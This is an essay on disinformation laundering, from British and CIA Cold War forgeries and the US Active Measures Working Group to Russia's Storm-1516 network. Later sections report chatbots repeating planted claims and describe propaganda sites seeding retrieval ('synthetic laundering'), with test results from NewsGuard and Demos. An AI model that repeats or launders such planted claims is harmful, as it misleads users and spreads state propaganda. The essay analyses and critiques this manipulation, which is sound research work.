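After Israel defeated Egypt, Syria and Jordan in June 1967, IRD forged a press release from Novosti, the Soviet news agency. It included the usual declarations of friendship, but also claimed that Moscow had urged the Egyptian president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, not to start a war, and complained about "the complete wastage of so much expensive military equipment". Soviet leaders were in fact furious about the lost weapons, but had not said so publicly.

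IRD then forged a reply in a leaflet purporting to come from the Muslim Brotherhood, which attacked the "filthy-tongued atheists" in Moscow for blaming the defeat on superstitious peasants. A third text, from an invented League of Believers, blamed the defeat on atheist arms. IRD had written all three texts in London, but readers in the region saw an argument between the Soviet Union and offended Muslims.

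In the first step, newspapers from Pakistan to the Middle East picked up the Novosti release. Some reported it as fact and others discussed whether it was authentic. Morocco's official news agency picked up another Brotherhood forgery in August. The row also reached the *Guardian* and the *Washington Post*, though it is unclear whether they learned of it from the regional press or received copies themselves. Moscow denied having written the release, but some papers that reported the denial still quoted the text and asked whether it was a "forgery or faux-pas". Because the denial was real news, it gave editors a reason to repeat the forged text.

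So a British forgery reached readers in Britain through one of their own newspapers. IRD also planted material at home on purpose, so some of what Britons read from it was not blowback. Fletcher, Brock and Kelly (1978), in *How the FO waged secret propaganda war in Britain*, found that the department had put money and material into books from respectable publishers and into trade union literature.

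The Novosti operation was unusually successful. According to IRD's records, only about one in ten of the department's forgeries and leaflets from invented groups drew any press reaction. Officials defended the rest by saying they knew from experience that such material often did damage. That claim is hard to check, and it did not convince their superiors.

### Why the stories came home

Current and former CIA officers told the U.S. Senate committee that they could not shield Americans from "fallout", their term for planted stories that made their way back to the United States. One former head of the agency's covert operations said that British intelligence in the nineteenth century could plant an outrageous story in a local paper and trust that nobody elsewhere would hear of it, whereas by the 1970s the Associated Press might pick up any hard-hitting article and print it in the United States.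 He still thought the agency would be "fools" to give up the practice.

The CIA's choice of outlets made its planted stories more likely to reach the American press, because American correspondents abroad regularly read the English-language papers it used. The better a planted story was, the more reason correspondents had to use it. Most of the former officers who spoke to the *New York Times* said they had worried about this blowback but were helpless to avoid it.

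Americans' exposure to CIA propaganda is harder to excuse as accidental for books than for newspaper articles. The CIA produced, subsidised or sponsored well over a thousand books before the end of 1967, about a quarter of them in English. Agency records from that year say that certain books on China "circulate principally in the U.S. as a prelude to later distribution abroad". If those books reached American readers first, that exposure was planned. E. Howard Hunt, who had handled the agency's contacts with American publishers, testified that Americans were "definitely" a likely audience for its English-language books, and doubted that many copies of some titles had any effect abroad.

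The committee worried most about subjects on which Americans had few other sources, which today would count as data voids. Few Western journalists or scholars could travel in China in the 1960s. An American who read a supposed Chinese defector's memoir had little to compare it with, and could not know that the CIA had been involved in producing it.

### Who knew which stories were false

"Black" operations spread propaganda that seemed to come from an unfriendly source. If one might influence senior American officials or intelligence estimates, CIA rules required the agency's operations branch to notify its analysts and other intelligence agencies. The CIA also coordinated regularly with the State Department's intelligence bureau to keep the government from being deceived by its own propaganda.

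The rule did not cover propaganda from apparently friendly or neutral sources, such as the Saigon magazine, and it did not cover Congress or the public. Cormac cites an estimate that black operations made up only about 2 percent of the CIA's propaganda activity. If that is roughly right, then in nearly all cases no rule required anyone to tell an official that an article he had read in his morning paper was planted. No one could issue a public correction without exposing the outlet and the agency behind it.

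### The rules that followed

The first restrictions came in 1967, after *Ramparts* magazine exposed the CIA's funding of the National Student Association. President Lyndon Johnson accepted a ban on covert support for American educational and voluntary organisations, and Desmond FitzGerald, who ran the agency's covert operations, ordered his staff to stop publishing books, magazines and newspapers in the United States. In the same order he called fallout from the foreign publications the agency supported "inevitable and consequently permissible". The CIA published some 250 books abroad over the next few years, most in foreign languages, and decided to keep funding a foreign-based news feature service.

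In February 1976 George Bush, the new CIA director, announced that the agency would no longer pay or contract with correspondents accredited to American news organisations. At the time, the agency had covert relationships with about 50 American journalists or media employees. Fewer than half of these relationships ended under the new rule, which did not cover freelance writers or media staff without accreditation.

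It also did not cover foreign journalists working for foreign outlets, who were the best placed to start a laundering chain. The American Society of Newspaper Editors asked the agency in late 1977 to stop using them too. According to Hernandez's *CIA OK to use foreign journalists*, Stansfield Turner, then the CIA's director, replied that he accepted limits on using American journalists because of their special constitutional status but saw no legal barrier to working with foreign ones.

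These rules protected the independence of American reporters, so readers could be somewhat more confident that a correspondent was not on the CIA's payroll. But the rules did little to prevent blowback, because an honest American reporter could still copy a planted story from a foreign paper, as honest reporters had before.

David Owen, Britain's foreign secretary, closed IRD in 1977, partly because he thought covert work should not go on in a "grey zone" outside the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6). MI6 took over the department's black propaganda.

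### Once others copy the text

In the 1960 brief, IRD's officials wrote that an operation, once launched, "is usually out of our control" and that its effects were largely unpredictable. They were cheerful about this, and thought a forgery could be worth sending even if it only made communist security services waste time looking for its author.

Unexpected results sometimes pleased the forgers at IRD. In 1974 the department forged a circular from the World Peace Council, the Soviet front group, about the exiled novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn. The council's denial reached more people than the forgery had, and drew attention to the council's silence about him. In Kenya in 1965, IRD invented a pro-Chinese "People's Front of East Africa" that backed the politician Oginga Odinga against the government. Local papers took the group's leaflet as genuine. President Jomo Kenyatta blamed China, as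 the forgers presumably hoped, but Odinga suspected the CIA.

An opponent could also exploit a fake group. IRD invented the Freedom for Africa Movement to attack Soviet and Chinese influence, and opened the group's leaflets with a greeting to "Loyal African Brothers". The Soviets then forged a leaflet in the group's name that accused the CIA of bribery in Africa. According to Cormac's *Hans Welser and John Rayner*, Rayner, who wrote much of IRD's black propaganda, wanted to use the Soviet text in his next pamphlet because it made the group look more real. His superiors reprimanded him and asked what the Americans would say.

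The real group's members could have disowned the Soviet leaflet, but the invented group had no members to do so, and its inventors could not come forward without revealing what they had done. The CIA likewise could not correct a false story in an American newspaper without admitting its role. It ran Forum World Features, so it could choose what Forum sent to the *Washington Post*, but it had no control over articles the Associated Press found in foreign papers. Books stayed in circulation longest. When Fletcher and his colleagues wrote about IRD in January 1978, the department had closed, but public, school and university libraries were still lending some of the books it had supported.

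## How the Active Measures Working Group traced and exposed disinformation

In the summer of 1981 the US government set up the Active Measures Working Group, a small committee to find Soviet disinformation and expose it in public. The group met part-time, had no budget of its own and grew to about 20 people. Unlike the CIA officers and British forgers who planted stories abroad, its members could expose a fake without revealing an operation of their own.

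Schoen and Lamb interviewed many former members for their detailed history of the group. They also wanted the US government to set up similar bodies again, so their description of the group's methods is easier to trust than their assessment of its success.

### Why Washington began to answer

American officials had been identifying forgeries for decades. In 1961 they told a Senate committee about 31 documents that they considered communist fakes, according to the State Department paper *Soviet Active Measures* (1983). By 1975, however, nobody in the government was organising a public response. Successive presidents did not want lesser disputes to get in the way of arms agreements with Moscow, and many diplomats thought that replying to a lie would only dignify it.

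Ronald Reagan's administration took a harder line. Two State Department officials, Mark Palmer and Robert Peck, asked Dennis Kux, a career diplomat, to organise a response. Kux's office handled the department's dealings with the CIA, which had most of the information. Some people at the CIA apparently also wanted the State Department to lead, because readers were more likely to believe diplomats than a spy agency. Kux brought in representatives from the CIA, the FBI, the Defense Department and the US Information Agency (USIA), which ran American information offices abroad.

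The working group limited itself to exposing disinformation. A separate, classified group at the National Security Council ran its own operations against the Soviet Union from December 1983.

### Report-Analyze-Publicize

Kux's group called its method Report-Analyze-Publicize. At first, the CIA passed along most of the forgeries the group saw. The group then told USIA's offices overseas to send in every forged document and suspect news story they came across. Laundered stories often began in newspapers that few people in Washington read, so the group depended on people who read the local press every day.

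State Department analysts and CIA specialists then examined the material. They could compare each new document with the forgeries in a computerised database that the CIA kept. According to Kux, his assistant Bill Young came to know the KGB's main forgers so well that he could tell their work apart.

Defectors explained how Soviet-bloc intelligence services operated. Ladislav Bittman, a Czechoslovak intelligence officer who defected in 1968, had described how his service prepared and distributed forged documents. He had also helped write *Who's Who in the CIA*, a book that mixed real CIA officers with other Americans serving abroad. Stanislav Levchenko had run the KGB's active measures in Tokyo until he defected in October 1979, and he briefed American officials while the CIA was still debriefing him. Both men could explain what the forgers were trying to achieve, though they could not identify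 documents forged after they left. Levchenko in particular persuaded doubtful diplomats that the problem deserved their time.

The last step was publication. On 9 October 1981 the State Department issued Special Report 88, a four-page description of Soviet methods with examples, and sent 14,000 copies to news organisations and other readers around the world. The group followed it with a series of short papers called Foreign Affairs Notes, most of them by a young analyst, David Hertzberg. From 1983 members also went on tours that one of them called "truth squads". The American embassy would brief them on Monday. They would brief the host country's intelligence services on Tuesday morning and its journalists that afternoon, and fly to the next country on Wednesday. By the autumn of 1985 the group had produced 20 publications and visited more than 20 countries.

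Publication was often the hardest step, because the best evidence was secret. When Hertzberg compiled a list of Soviet officials expelled by other countries, the CIA objected to its release, and he had to rebuild it from public sources. The CIA and FBI decided in advance what their representatives could share. When Kathleen Bailey, who led the group in 1986 and 1987, could not check a claim without asking an agency to reveal its source, she cut the claim.

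### Mistakes in the documents

When a suspect document arrived, analysts first judged how well it was made. The KGB's forgers were professionals, so clumsy work suggested Libya or a crank. Next they looked for small errors. The State Department occasionally changed its cable numbering and subject codes, so a forger who copied an old cable would reproduce the old system. Finally, they asked whom the document would hurt and whether it matched that month's Soviet propaganda.

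Some of the forgeries were so good that the group had to examine them detail by detail. In July 1983, cables appeared that purported to come from the American embassy in Rome and made the United States appear responsible for the shooting of Pope John Paul II two years earlier. One clue was the spelling of "Brasilia", which suggested that the writer had transliterated it from Russian. The group exposed the cables that September in a special report, the US State Department's second *Soviet Active Measures* (1983). The report also covered accusations that American ambassadors had plotted an assassination in Nigeria and a coup in Ghana.

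Herbert Romerstein, USIA's expert on Soviet disinformation, described further signs of forgery to two columnists. Anderson and Van Atta (1985), in *KGB's Attempts at Political Forgery*, warned readers to be suspicious of documents that arrived in plain envelopes with no return address. One example was a 1982 memo supposedly by Malcolm Baldrige, the commerce secretary, which spelled his name "Baldridge". Another supposedly internal US government memo called the CIA "Competent Bodies", a literal translation of a Soviet term for the secret services.

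These clues vary in strength. Plenty of Americans would misspell Baldrige, so that error suggests that the document is fake, but not that it is Soviet. The phrase "Competent Bodies" is stronger evidence of Soviet origin, because few people outside the Soviet bloc would write it. A document's political message is weaker evidence than either, because many people who had nothing to do with the KGB also wanted to embarrass Reagan.

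The group learned to be careful after a reporter from TASS, the Soviet news agency, picked apart its facts at an early press conference. Kux called it his "bleakest day in the Foreign Service". From then on, the group accused Moscow only when it thought its evidence would "get a grand jury indictment", which meant showing probable cause that a document was false and that the Soviets were behind it. A grand jury requires much less proof than a trial jury, so this standard still left room for error.

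In 1983 the group nearly attributed a fake tape recording to the Soviet Union by mistake. The tape seemed to contain a conversation between Reagan and Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, that put her in a bad light. The group correctly announced that it was a fake and came close to telling CBS that it was Soviet, but members hesitated because it did more damage to Thatcher than to Reagan. In January 1984 the British punk band Crass admitted making the tape in a recording studio.

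### The marked letter

In one case, a USIA official prepared evidence of a forgery before the forger had started work. The Christian Science Monitor's *Forgeries from Moscow* reports that the official had written an unclassified letter to an American general, Robert Schweitzer. Vaclav Zluva, press attaché at the Czechoslovak embassy in Washington, asked for a copy. The official agreed, but first marked the copy so that he could recognise it later.

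Later, the *Washington Post* and *U.S. News & World Report* received anonymous copies of what looked like another letter from the same official, this time to Senator David Durenberger. It described a nonexistent USIA campaign to exaggerate the number of deaths at Chernobyl, the Soviet nuclear power station that exploded in April 1986. The forger had kept the letterhead and signature from the earlier letter and replaced the text between them, but the official's marks were still on the page.

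The official was almost certainly Romerstein, although the *Christian Science Monitor* describes the marking without naming the official. Schoen and Lamb do not mention the marking, but they write that the Soviets produced a forgery against Romerstein in 1986 and that he showed the *Washington Post* why it was fake. The newspaper then ran a detailed article on Soviet forgeries instead of the story the forger had wanted.

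The official had planted the marks himself and knew whom he had given them to, so he could use them as a tracer. An investigator following a story about forty-one drums, by contrast, depends on the liar having invented something memorable. The marks led only as far as Prague. Zluva denied any part in the forgery but admitted sending the letter home, and The Christian Science Monitor thought it had probably gone on to Moscow, so either government could have written the new text.

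### From threatening letters to a public answer

The Olympic letters of 1984 show the whole method, including its dependence on spies. The KGB wanted revenge for the American boycott of the 1980 Moscow Games. In July 1984, shortly before the Los Angeles Games, the Olympic committees of several African countries received letters from Washington, signed "Ku Klux Klan", that threatened their athletes.

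African governments were alarmed, and the group was under pressure to respond quickly. Its analysts found grammatical mistakes in the letters that were typical of a Russian speaker. The signature was also wrong, since real Klan organisations used longer titles such as "Invisible Empire of the Ku Klux Klan". These errors were good evidence that the letters were fake, but they could not establish who had sent them.

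Textual analysis had raised the suspicion that the letters were Soviet forgeries, and an FBI source inside the KGB who had helped produce them confirmed it. Publishing his information could have led to his death, so the group worked out ways to disguise its origin, and the FBI eventually agreed to release part of it. The group then stated publicly that the letters were Soviet forgeries, though the public had to take some of this on trust because part of the evidence stayed secret. American diplomats and USIA staff reassured the countries that had received the letters.

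According to Schoen and Lamb, no African country withdrew its athletes. The group wanted this result, but nobody knows whether any country would have withdrawn if the group had not intervened.

Public exposure also showed the Soviet side which errors to correct. After American newspapers explained the mistake in the signature, TASS reported that the letters had been signed "Invisible Empire", as Anderson and Van Atta noticed. Anyone with an original letter could see that this was untrue, but readers of TASS did not have one. A careful forger could also avoid any error that the group had explained in public.

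### The cases it left alone

The group picked cases it could prove with material it could publish. This protected its reputation but made its publications a poor sample of Soviet disinformation. Forgeries are prominent partly because investigators can check a forged document for mistakes, whereas a rumour or an article by a sympathetic journalist gives them much less to examine.

For political reasons, the group also avoided the topics of Soviet payments to American journalists and Soviet influence in allied countries. The State Department's regional offices sometimes objected that an exposure would embarrass friendly people who had been deceived, and Bailey dropped some details to satisfy the offices.

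The group could not expose allies' forgeries either. Israeli officials once forged a transcript of a meeting between Caspar Weinberger, the defense secretary, and the Saudi government about the sale of tanks. They gave it to Ed Koch, the mayor of New York, who wrote to Weinberger demanding an explanation. Kux called one of Koch's aides and learned that the transcript had come from the Israeli consul general. Kux recalled that when the group drafted a press statement, its superiors told it to "go away and shut up".

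A reader of the group's papers could therefore conclude that only communist governments forged documents. Romerstein encouraged that view by telling Anderson and Van Atta that political forgery was foreign to the US government and that he had never seen a forged letter from a Soviet leader. But Britain's Information Research Department had forged a Soviet press release in 1967, and Schoen and Lamb note that the Iran-Contra investigation found a similar group within Reagan's administration that had made forgeries.

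### Four years to answer the AIDS story

The group was slow to respond to the most successful Soviet story of the decade. *Patriot* printed its letter about AIDS in July 1983, and the Soviet press took up the accusation in October 1985. The group's first Foreign Affairs Note devoted to the story came out in July 1987, after it had appeared on American television.

Part of the explanation is that the group had no permanent head when the story took off. Kux had rotated to another post in January 1984. His second successor, Lucian Heichler, retired in the autumn of 1985, just as *Literaturnaya Gazeta* was publishing its article. A series of acting heads then ran the group until Bailey took over. The story was also harder to disprove than a forged cable because it had no letterhead or signature to check, and the group needed virologists to refute it.

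Congress pushed the group to write longer reports. Newt Gingrich, then a Republican congressman, had sponsored a law that required a public report on Soviet active measures, and the group delivered the first in August 1986. The US State Department published the second in August 1987, with *Pravda*'s cartoon of the officer and the test tube on its cover. Its chapter on AIDS explained why the accusation was false, traced how it spread from country to country, and noted that Viktor Zhdanov, the leading Soviet scientist working on the virus, disbelieved the accusation.

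### Gorbachev's complaint

Almost nobody read the 1987 report at first. That October, George Shultz, the secretary of state, went to Moscow to prepare for a summit, and Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, held up a heavily underlined copy. He complained of its "shocking revelations" and accused the Americans of "nourishing hatred" towards his country. Shultz had not read it, but he refused to apologise and told Gorbachev that the Soviet claims about AIDS were "bum dope". Schoen and Lamb date the argument to 27 October, but it must have happened earlier, because their notes cite a 23 October TASS report on the meeting.

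Gorbachev's complaint brought the report more attention than its publishers had. American journalists wanted to know what had made him so angry, and the report became required reading in Washington.

On 30 October the Soviet Union promised to disavow the AIDS story. In early November *Izvestia*, the government newspaper, published an article in which two Soviet scientists rejected the accusation and said they had protested against it earlier. Gorbachev told Charles Wick, the director of USIA, that there would be "no more disinformation". The KGB did not stop entirely, and one Soviet newspaper later revived the AIDS story on the grounds that the press was free to "report different views".

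The two governments then set up a direct channel for complaints. In September 1988 Wick and Valentin Falin, the head of Novosti, agreed that their officials would meet to discuss false stories, and in November they added a fax link so that either side could object immediately. Soviet leaders had reason to like this arrangement because it moved the argument out of the newspapers. A fax to Moscow might get a story corrected sooner, but it would not warn an editor in Lagos or Delhi who was about to print it.

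### Whether exposure changed Soviet policy

Schoen and Lamb credit the group with helping to convince Gorbachev that disinformation did him more harm than good. They concede that he might have come to that view anyway, but claim that the group's work made him decide sooner.

The timing supports them. Until the meeting with Shultz, the Soviet press had dismissed the report as lies. Within about a week of Gorbachev's complaint, his government promised to withdraw the story. The AIDS campaign had grown enormously during Gorbachev's two and a half years in power, so his general wish for better relations cannot by itself explain why the change came that autumn.

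Exposure had achieved much less under earlier Soviet leaders. In 1983 the group published an accurate paper on a peace assembly that the World Peace Council was organising in Prague, and Moscow television responded by calling the State Department's staff "chronic liars". The group was using much the same method in 1987, but the report could embarrass Gorbachev because he wanted something from Washington and cared what the Americans thought. He was weeks away from signing a treaty to abolish a whole class of nuclear missiles, and Shultz was the most sympathetic senior American he dealt with.

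The United States refused to cooperate with the Soviet Union on AIDS research as long as the campaign continued. This gave Soviet scientists a practical reason to want the story withdrawn, and two of them signed the retraction. Their interest in cooperation also helps explain why Moscow gave up the AIDS story while other disinformation went on.

These explanations are compatible. The treaty and the research gave Gorbachev reasons to remove an irritant, and the report identified exactly which story the Americans objected to and made it hard for him to deny. The group probably hastened the retraction of one story, but the evidence that it changed Soviet policy more broadly is weak.

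Some of the other evidence for the group's success is weaker still. The number of Soviet forgeries that the Americans detected rose from 4 in 1980 to 12 in 1983, which Schoen and Lamb take as a sign that Moscow was redoubling its efforts. But the group had begun asking every USIA office to look for forgeries during those years, so the rise may reflect a wider search. Schoen and Lamb also suggest that the group helped drive Soviet spending on disinformation to as much as five times the CIA's earlier estimate of $3–4 billion a year. The higher figure comes from unnamed "insiders", and even if it is right, spending may have risen for other reasons. Abrams (2016), in *Beyond Propaganda*, quotes Schoen and Lamb's favourable verdict at length but adds no new support for it.

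There is better evidence that the group made individual editors and officials more careful. An Austrian publication that received a forged document checked with the American embassy in Vienna first, and the Austrian press then reported the incident as an example of Soviet disinformation. Officials in a Latin American country also checked with the Americans when they received a memorandum, forged in Reagan's name, about a military force for the region. Other fakes lasted much longer. A speech that the Soviets forged in 1982 in the name of Jeane Kirkpatrick, the American ambassador to the United Nations, was still circulating in 1986. Nobody surveyed foreign opinion before and after the group's visits, so its effect on ordinary readers is unknown.

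The work was cheap. Printing and mailing 5,000 copies of the 1987 report cost $12,000. Abrams cites an estimate that the Soviet active measures apparatus employed up to 15,000 people at its peak, so even a modest effect would have been good value.

### Decline after 1988

The group's greatest success also lost it the State Department's support. An anonymous State Department intelligence officer told Schoen and Lamb that Shultz came home annoyed at the trouble the report had caused and ordered his staff not to produce another. Bailey left at the end of 1987, the last Foreign Affairs Note appeared in January 1988, and Hertzberg moved to another job that spring. Many of the group's White House supporters had already lost their posts in the Iran-Contra scandal, and as relations with Moscow improved, few officials saw a need to replace them.

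Congress assigned the next report to USIA, which published a 143-page report in March 1988. According to minulost.cz, a Czech website, the Czechoslovak intelligence service obtained a summary of the press release and put it in its files on active measures. The Soviets may have learned about the group itself more directly, because Robert Hanssen, one of the FBI officers who attended its later meetings, was spying for Moscow.

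The CIA and FBI began to send less experienced people, and meetings became monthly and then rarer. The State Department published one more annual report, in 1989, but the information in it was already a year old, and the Berlin Wall fell soon afterwards. Todd Leventhal of USIA wrote the final report in June 1992, six months after the Soviet Union dissolved. He warned that large parts of the Soviet disinformation apparatus were still working, now mostly for Russia. By then, USIA was moving the money for its two disinformation posts to other purposes.

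## Storm-1516: fabricated stories passed through foreign newspapers and imitation news sites

Storm-1516 is Microsoft's name for a Russian operation that spreads invented scandals about Ukraine and Western politicians. The Media Forensics Hub, a research centre at Clemson University, first identified it publicly in December 2023. It was still active in 2026, when Darren Linvill, who runs the centre with Patrick Warren, told Jackson and Hendrix (2026), in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, that new stories had appeared the week before. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026) describes one of that year's fakes, which imitated a BBC report and linked Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, to a stolen Cézanne.

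Several Russian bodies seem to be involved in Storm-1516. Microsoft considers it a likely offshoot of the Internet Research Agency, the St Petersburg "troll factory" of the late Yevgeny Prigozhin. According to DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026), the US Treasury sanctioned a Russian think tank, the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, for directing and subsidising fakes about candidates in the 2024 American election. VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign digital interference, links the operation to a suspected officer of the GRU, Russian military intelligence. Leaked chats also suggest that an official in President Vladimir Putin's administration received reports on the stories. These accounts are compatible, since different bodies could supply the staff, money and approval, but it is unclear who gives the orders.

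### Two yachts

In November 2023 a YouTube account under the name Shahzad Nasir posted its only video, which told a fabricated story. In it, a supposed researcher claimed that Zelenskyy secretly owned two yachts worth $75 million, the *Lucky Me* and the *My Legacy*, which two brothers had bought on his behalf.

*The Islander*, a small website that Linvill and Warren list as Irish, published the yacht story on 21 November. Senenews, a news site in Senegal, followed on 23 November. DC Weekly, a site that looked like a Washington newspaper, ran it the next day under a headline ending "Proxy Yacht Scandal Rocks Ukraine". On 27 November, a post on X repeated the claim, credited *The Islander*, and drew 4.2 million views. Linvill and Warren counted at least 40,000 English-language posts about the yachts in all.

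Similar tales about villas, wineries and sports cars followed. Sadeghi writes that these corruption stories reached JD Vance, then a senator, and Congresswoman Marjorie Taylor Greene.

The stories also reached chatbots. When NewsGuard asked ten leading chatbots about the corruption stories, several repeated them as fact and cited Russian propaganda sites. Sadeghi, who described the test in June 2025, mentions the *My Legacy* as one of the details now tied to Zelenskyy online. She gives no separate date or score for the yacht stories, so their spread to chatbots is less well documented than the earlier steps.

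### The Cartier receipt

The dates above give the order in which the outlets published, but they don't prove that anyone arranged it. A story that followed the same route seven weeks earlier is better evidence that someone did.

On 30 September 2023, another YouTube account posted its only video, in which a young woman said she had been an intern at Cartier in New York. She claimed that Zelenskyy's wife, Olena Zelenska, had spent $1.1 million there and then had her fired, and she briefly held up a receipt. On 2 October NetAfrique, a French-language site in Burkina Faso, reported the video. At least four other African sites did so within hours, all with the video as their only evidence. One of them, *The Nation* in Nigeria, listed the article among its "sponsored content", which suggests that somebody paid for it but does not show who. Readers who followed a link from social media would not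 have seen the label.

DC Weekly ran the story on 3 October. The same day an X account called Woke Martin, whose 306 followers were all empty accounts, pasted the Nigerian article into replies to right-leaning influencers. One of them, Lord Bebo, shared the story the next day and got nearly 750,000 views. On 4 and 5 October more than three dozen Russian news outlets reported it and named *The Nation* as the original source, much as *Literaturnaya Gazeta* had cited *Patriot*.

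On 7 October, a week after the video appeared, the Italian news site Open reported that the woman was a student and salon manager who lived in St Petersburg and had never worked for Cartier. This is the strongest evidence in either case, because it shows that somebody staged the first hop and connects that person with Russia.

Linvill and Warren think that most of the influencers were dupes who posted what their followers liked, although some had Russian ties. By 2025, at least a few were probably sharing stories on instruction. RFE/RL's *Kremlin-Backed Disinformation Unit Tied To Zelenskyy Dubai Apartment Hoax* (2026) describes an internal report from that year on a later hoax, which counted 19 "project contractors" who had shared it.

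### DC Weekly and John Mark Dougan

DC Weekly's "About Us" page described a weekly paper that had started more than 20 years earlier, but no such paper had existed. The site listed seventeen journalists, none of whom appears to have been real. The photo of its senior political correspondent, "Jessica Devlin", was actually of Judy Batalion, a bestselling author.

The site had published more than 40,000 stories by mid-November 2023, nearly all of them ordinary news stolen from other outlets. They served the same purpose as ten years of football results in a surrogate weekly. At first the operators copied articles from outlets such as RT, the Russian state broadcaster, and changed the name of the source. From 20 September 2023 they apparently used a language model to rewrite more than a hundred Fox News stories a day.

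Fewer than 1 percent of these stories included part of the model's instructions. One report of an execution in Florida ended with a note that the article had avoided "any mention of Fox News". Other notes referred to a "cynical tone" and to instructions to favour Republicans and criticise American support for Ukraine. These notes are more useful to investigators than the misspellings that gave away Soviet forgeries, because they show what the operators wanted as well as how they worked. ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch* describes a later study, led by Morgan Wack of Clemson, of nearly 23,000 DC Weekly articles. Wack's team found that the site's output doubled after it adopted AI and that its articles remained as persuasive as before.

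Technical records link DC Weekly to John Mark Dougan, a former Florida police officer who fled to Russia in 2016. When the site relaunched in April 2021, it shared an internet address with his personal website and with pages selling his books, and an early ownership record listed the name "Mark Dugan". This is good evidence that he hosted the site, but it doesn't show who made up the stories.

According to gnidaproject's *Recent Social Design Agency leak points to Storm-1516 coordination*, Dougan ran the group's fake news sites from late 2023 until late 2024. The US Treasury reported that a GRU unit had helped pay for an AI server and a network of 100 websites, almost certainly his. Gnidaproject found no clear sign that he ran the sites from 2025 onwards, though it recognised his voice in one video. By then the operators usually built a throwaway site for each story. These sites had no history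 to make them look respectable, but they were also too new to be on blocklists.

On 27 January 2025 Dougan told a round table in Moscow that by spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". The remark shows that he hoped to influence AI by then, but he made it more than a year after the yacht story, so it is poor evidence that anyone built DC Weekly with chatbots in mind. Dougan also had reason to exaggerate his usefulness to Russian officials, who evidently valued him. The Ukrainian Week's *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia’s disinformation networks* notes that Russia gave him a medal in December 2025, the same month the EU sanctioned him.

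Chatbots were repeating such stories before he spoke. In NewsGuard's first audit, which Sadeghi dates to July 2024, ten leading models repeated Storm-1516 claims 31.75 percent of the time. The models did not identify sites such as the "Boston Times" and the "Flagstaff Post" as Russian fronts.

### The comparison with Operation Denver

Linvill and Warren compare this chain with the KGB's AIDS campaign and argue that technology has made every stage cheaper. A video on a new account replaces the anonymous letter to the Indian daily *Patriot*, and small African and Arabic news sites replace the newspaper itself. Most of the supposed witnesses appear to be of African or Arab descent, which suits those sites and hides the Russian origin. Launching a website costs far less than founding a newspaper. The AIDS story took almost four years to get from *Patriot* to CBS, whereas the Cartier story had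 millions of views within days.

Linvill and Warren's most original claim is that the people behind DC Weekly built their own outlet for the last stage, whereas the KGB had to wait for a respectable Western outlet to take up its story. They call this newer approach "constructed integration".

The term overstates the standing of DC Weekly, which was another surrogate outlet with an American name, neither genuine nor widely trusted. By the researchers' own evidence, the Cartier story did worse in the mainstream press than the AIDS story had. CBS broadcast the Soviet charge without a rebuttal, but *Newsweek* was fact-checking the Cartier video within five days. The corruption stories came closer to integration when members of Congress repeated them. Linvill and Warren also admit that nobody can measure how much DC Weekly contributed.

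A later paper from the Clemson team, *State-sponsored agenda setting*, measures the stories' total effect on conversation instead. The team tracked 11 stories about the Zelenskyys' supposed extravagance using keywords such as "Cartier" and "yacht", because hardly anyone had mentioned them with Zelenskyy before. In the week after a story appeared, its keywords turned up in an average of 7.5 percent of all posts about him on X. A week later the share was 1 percent. The share of posts connecting him with corruption in general rose from 10 to about 17 percent.

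These counts include people who mocked or debunked the stories, so they measure attention rather than belief. Linvill thinks attention may be enough, because politicians can mistake what people are talking about for what people think.

### A claim less than a day old

The clearest case of chatbots quickly picking up a Storm-1516 story comes from the 2026 midterm elections. On 20 October a video, probably AI-generated, falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, of sexual abuse. More than 850,000 people saw it in a day. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that, in NewsGuard's tests, Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot were repeating the accusation by the next morning.

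The claim was too new to have come from training, so it came from either retrieval or the question itself. A model asked whether somebody faces an accusation may go along with it. This is quite possible for AI Overview, which cited pages that did not mention the matter. Jessica Brandt, who wrote the Council's article, doubts that the operators were targeting chatbots. They may just have benefited from the hours when no reliable page about the video existed.

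### The Demos test

In July 2026 the British think tank Demos published a much larger test in *GEO for Geopolitics*, by Miller, Perry and Devine. The test used 50 claims from ten articles by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights organisation that Prigozhin founded in 2021 and that the EU and the United States have sanctioned. The foundation is closely connected to Storm-1516. Alliance4Europe's *Still marching on(line)* identifies social media accounts that systematically promote both, and DC Weekly republished the foundation's reports.

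The researchers put the claims in English, French and German to models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Mistral, and collected 3,000 answers. Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, gives the results:

- 16.6 percent served the propagandists, by endorsing a claim, repeating it uncritically or presenting the foundation's reporting as a legitimate part of a debate.
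- 30.9 percent discussed the subject without warning the user about the sanctioned source.
- 52 percent rejected or debunked the claim in some way.

Combining the first two figures, which total nearly half, would be misleading because an answer in the middle group did not necessarily support the claim. In one of the worst examples, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini cited one of the foundation's articles as evidence that processed human flesh was going to Ukrainian army warehouses and shops. OpenAI replied that it had since retired this model and had only offered it to developers. Others in the test, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash, were also well behind the best models of 2026, so the percentages are a poor guide to what most users would have seen that summer.

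Miller's *AI Manipulation* (2026) reports that the models cited the foundation's material through 437 different links on a cluster of sites that reinforced one another. He calls this "synthetic laundering", in which one source looks like many. The links are good evidence that retrieval can supply a model with the foundation's pages. They don't show that the pages caused the answers, because the researchers' questions already contained the claims and the model might also have learned them in training. flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG*, a hostile blog review, criticizes the researchers for never checking which explanation was right. They could have started by asking the same questions with search switched off.

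The blogger's other main objection is about intent. Demos found that 98 percent of the foundation's pages it audited let AI crawlers extract unlimited text, and took this as a sign that someone had prepared the pages for machines. But a common WordPress plugin applies that setting by default, and the blogger found it on Demos's own website too. The setting is therefore not evidence of what the foundation wants, though Miller may still be right about that.

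### Eleven answers about rock stars

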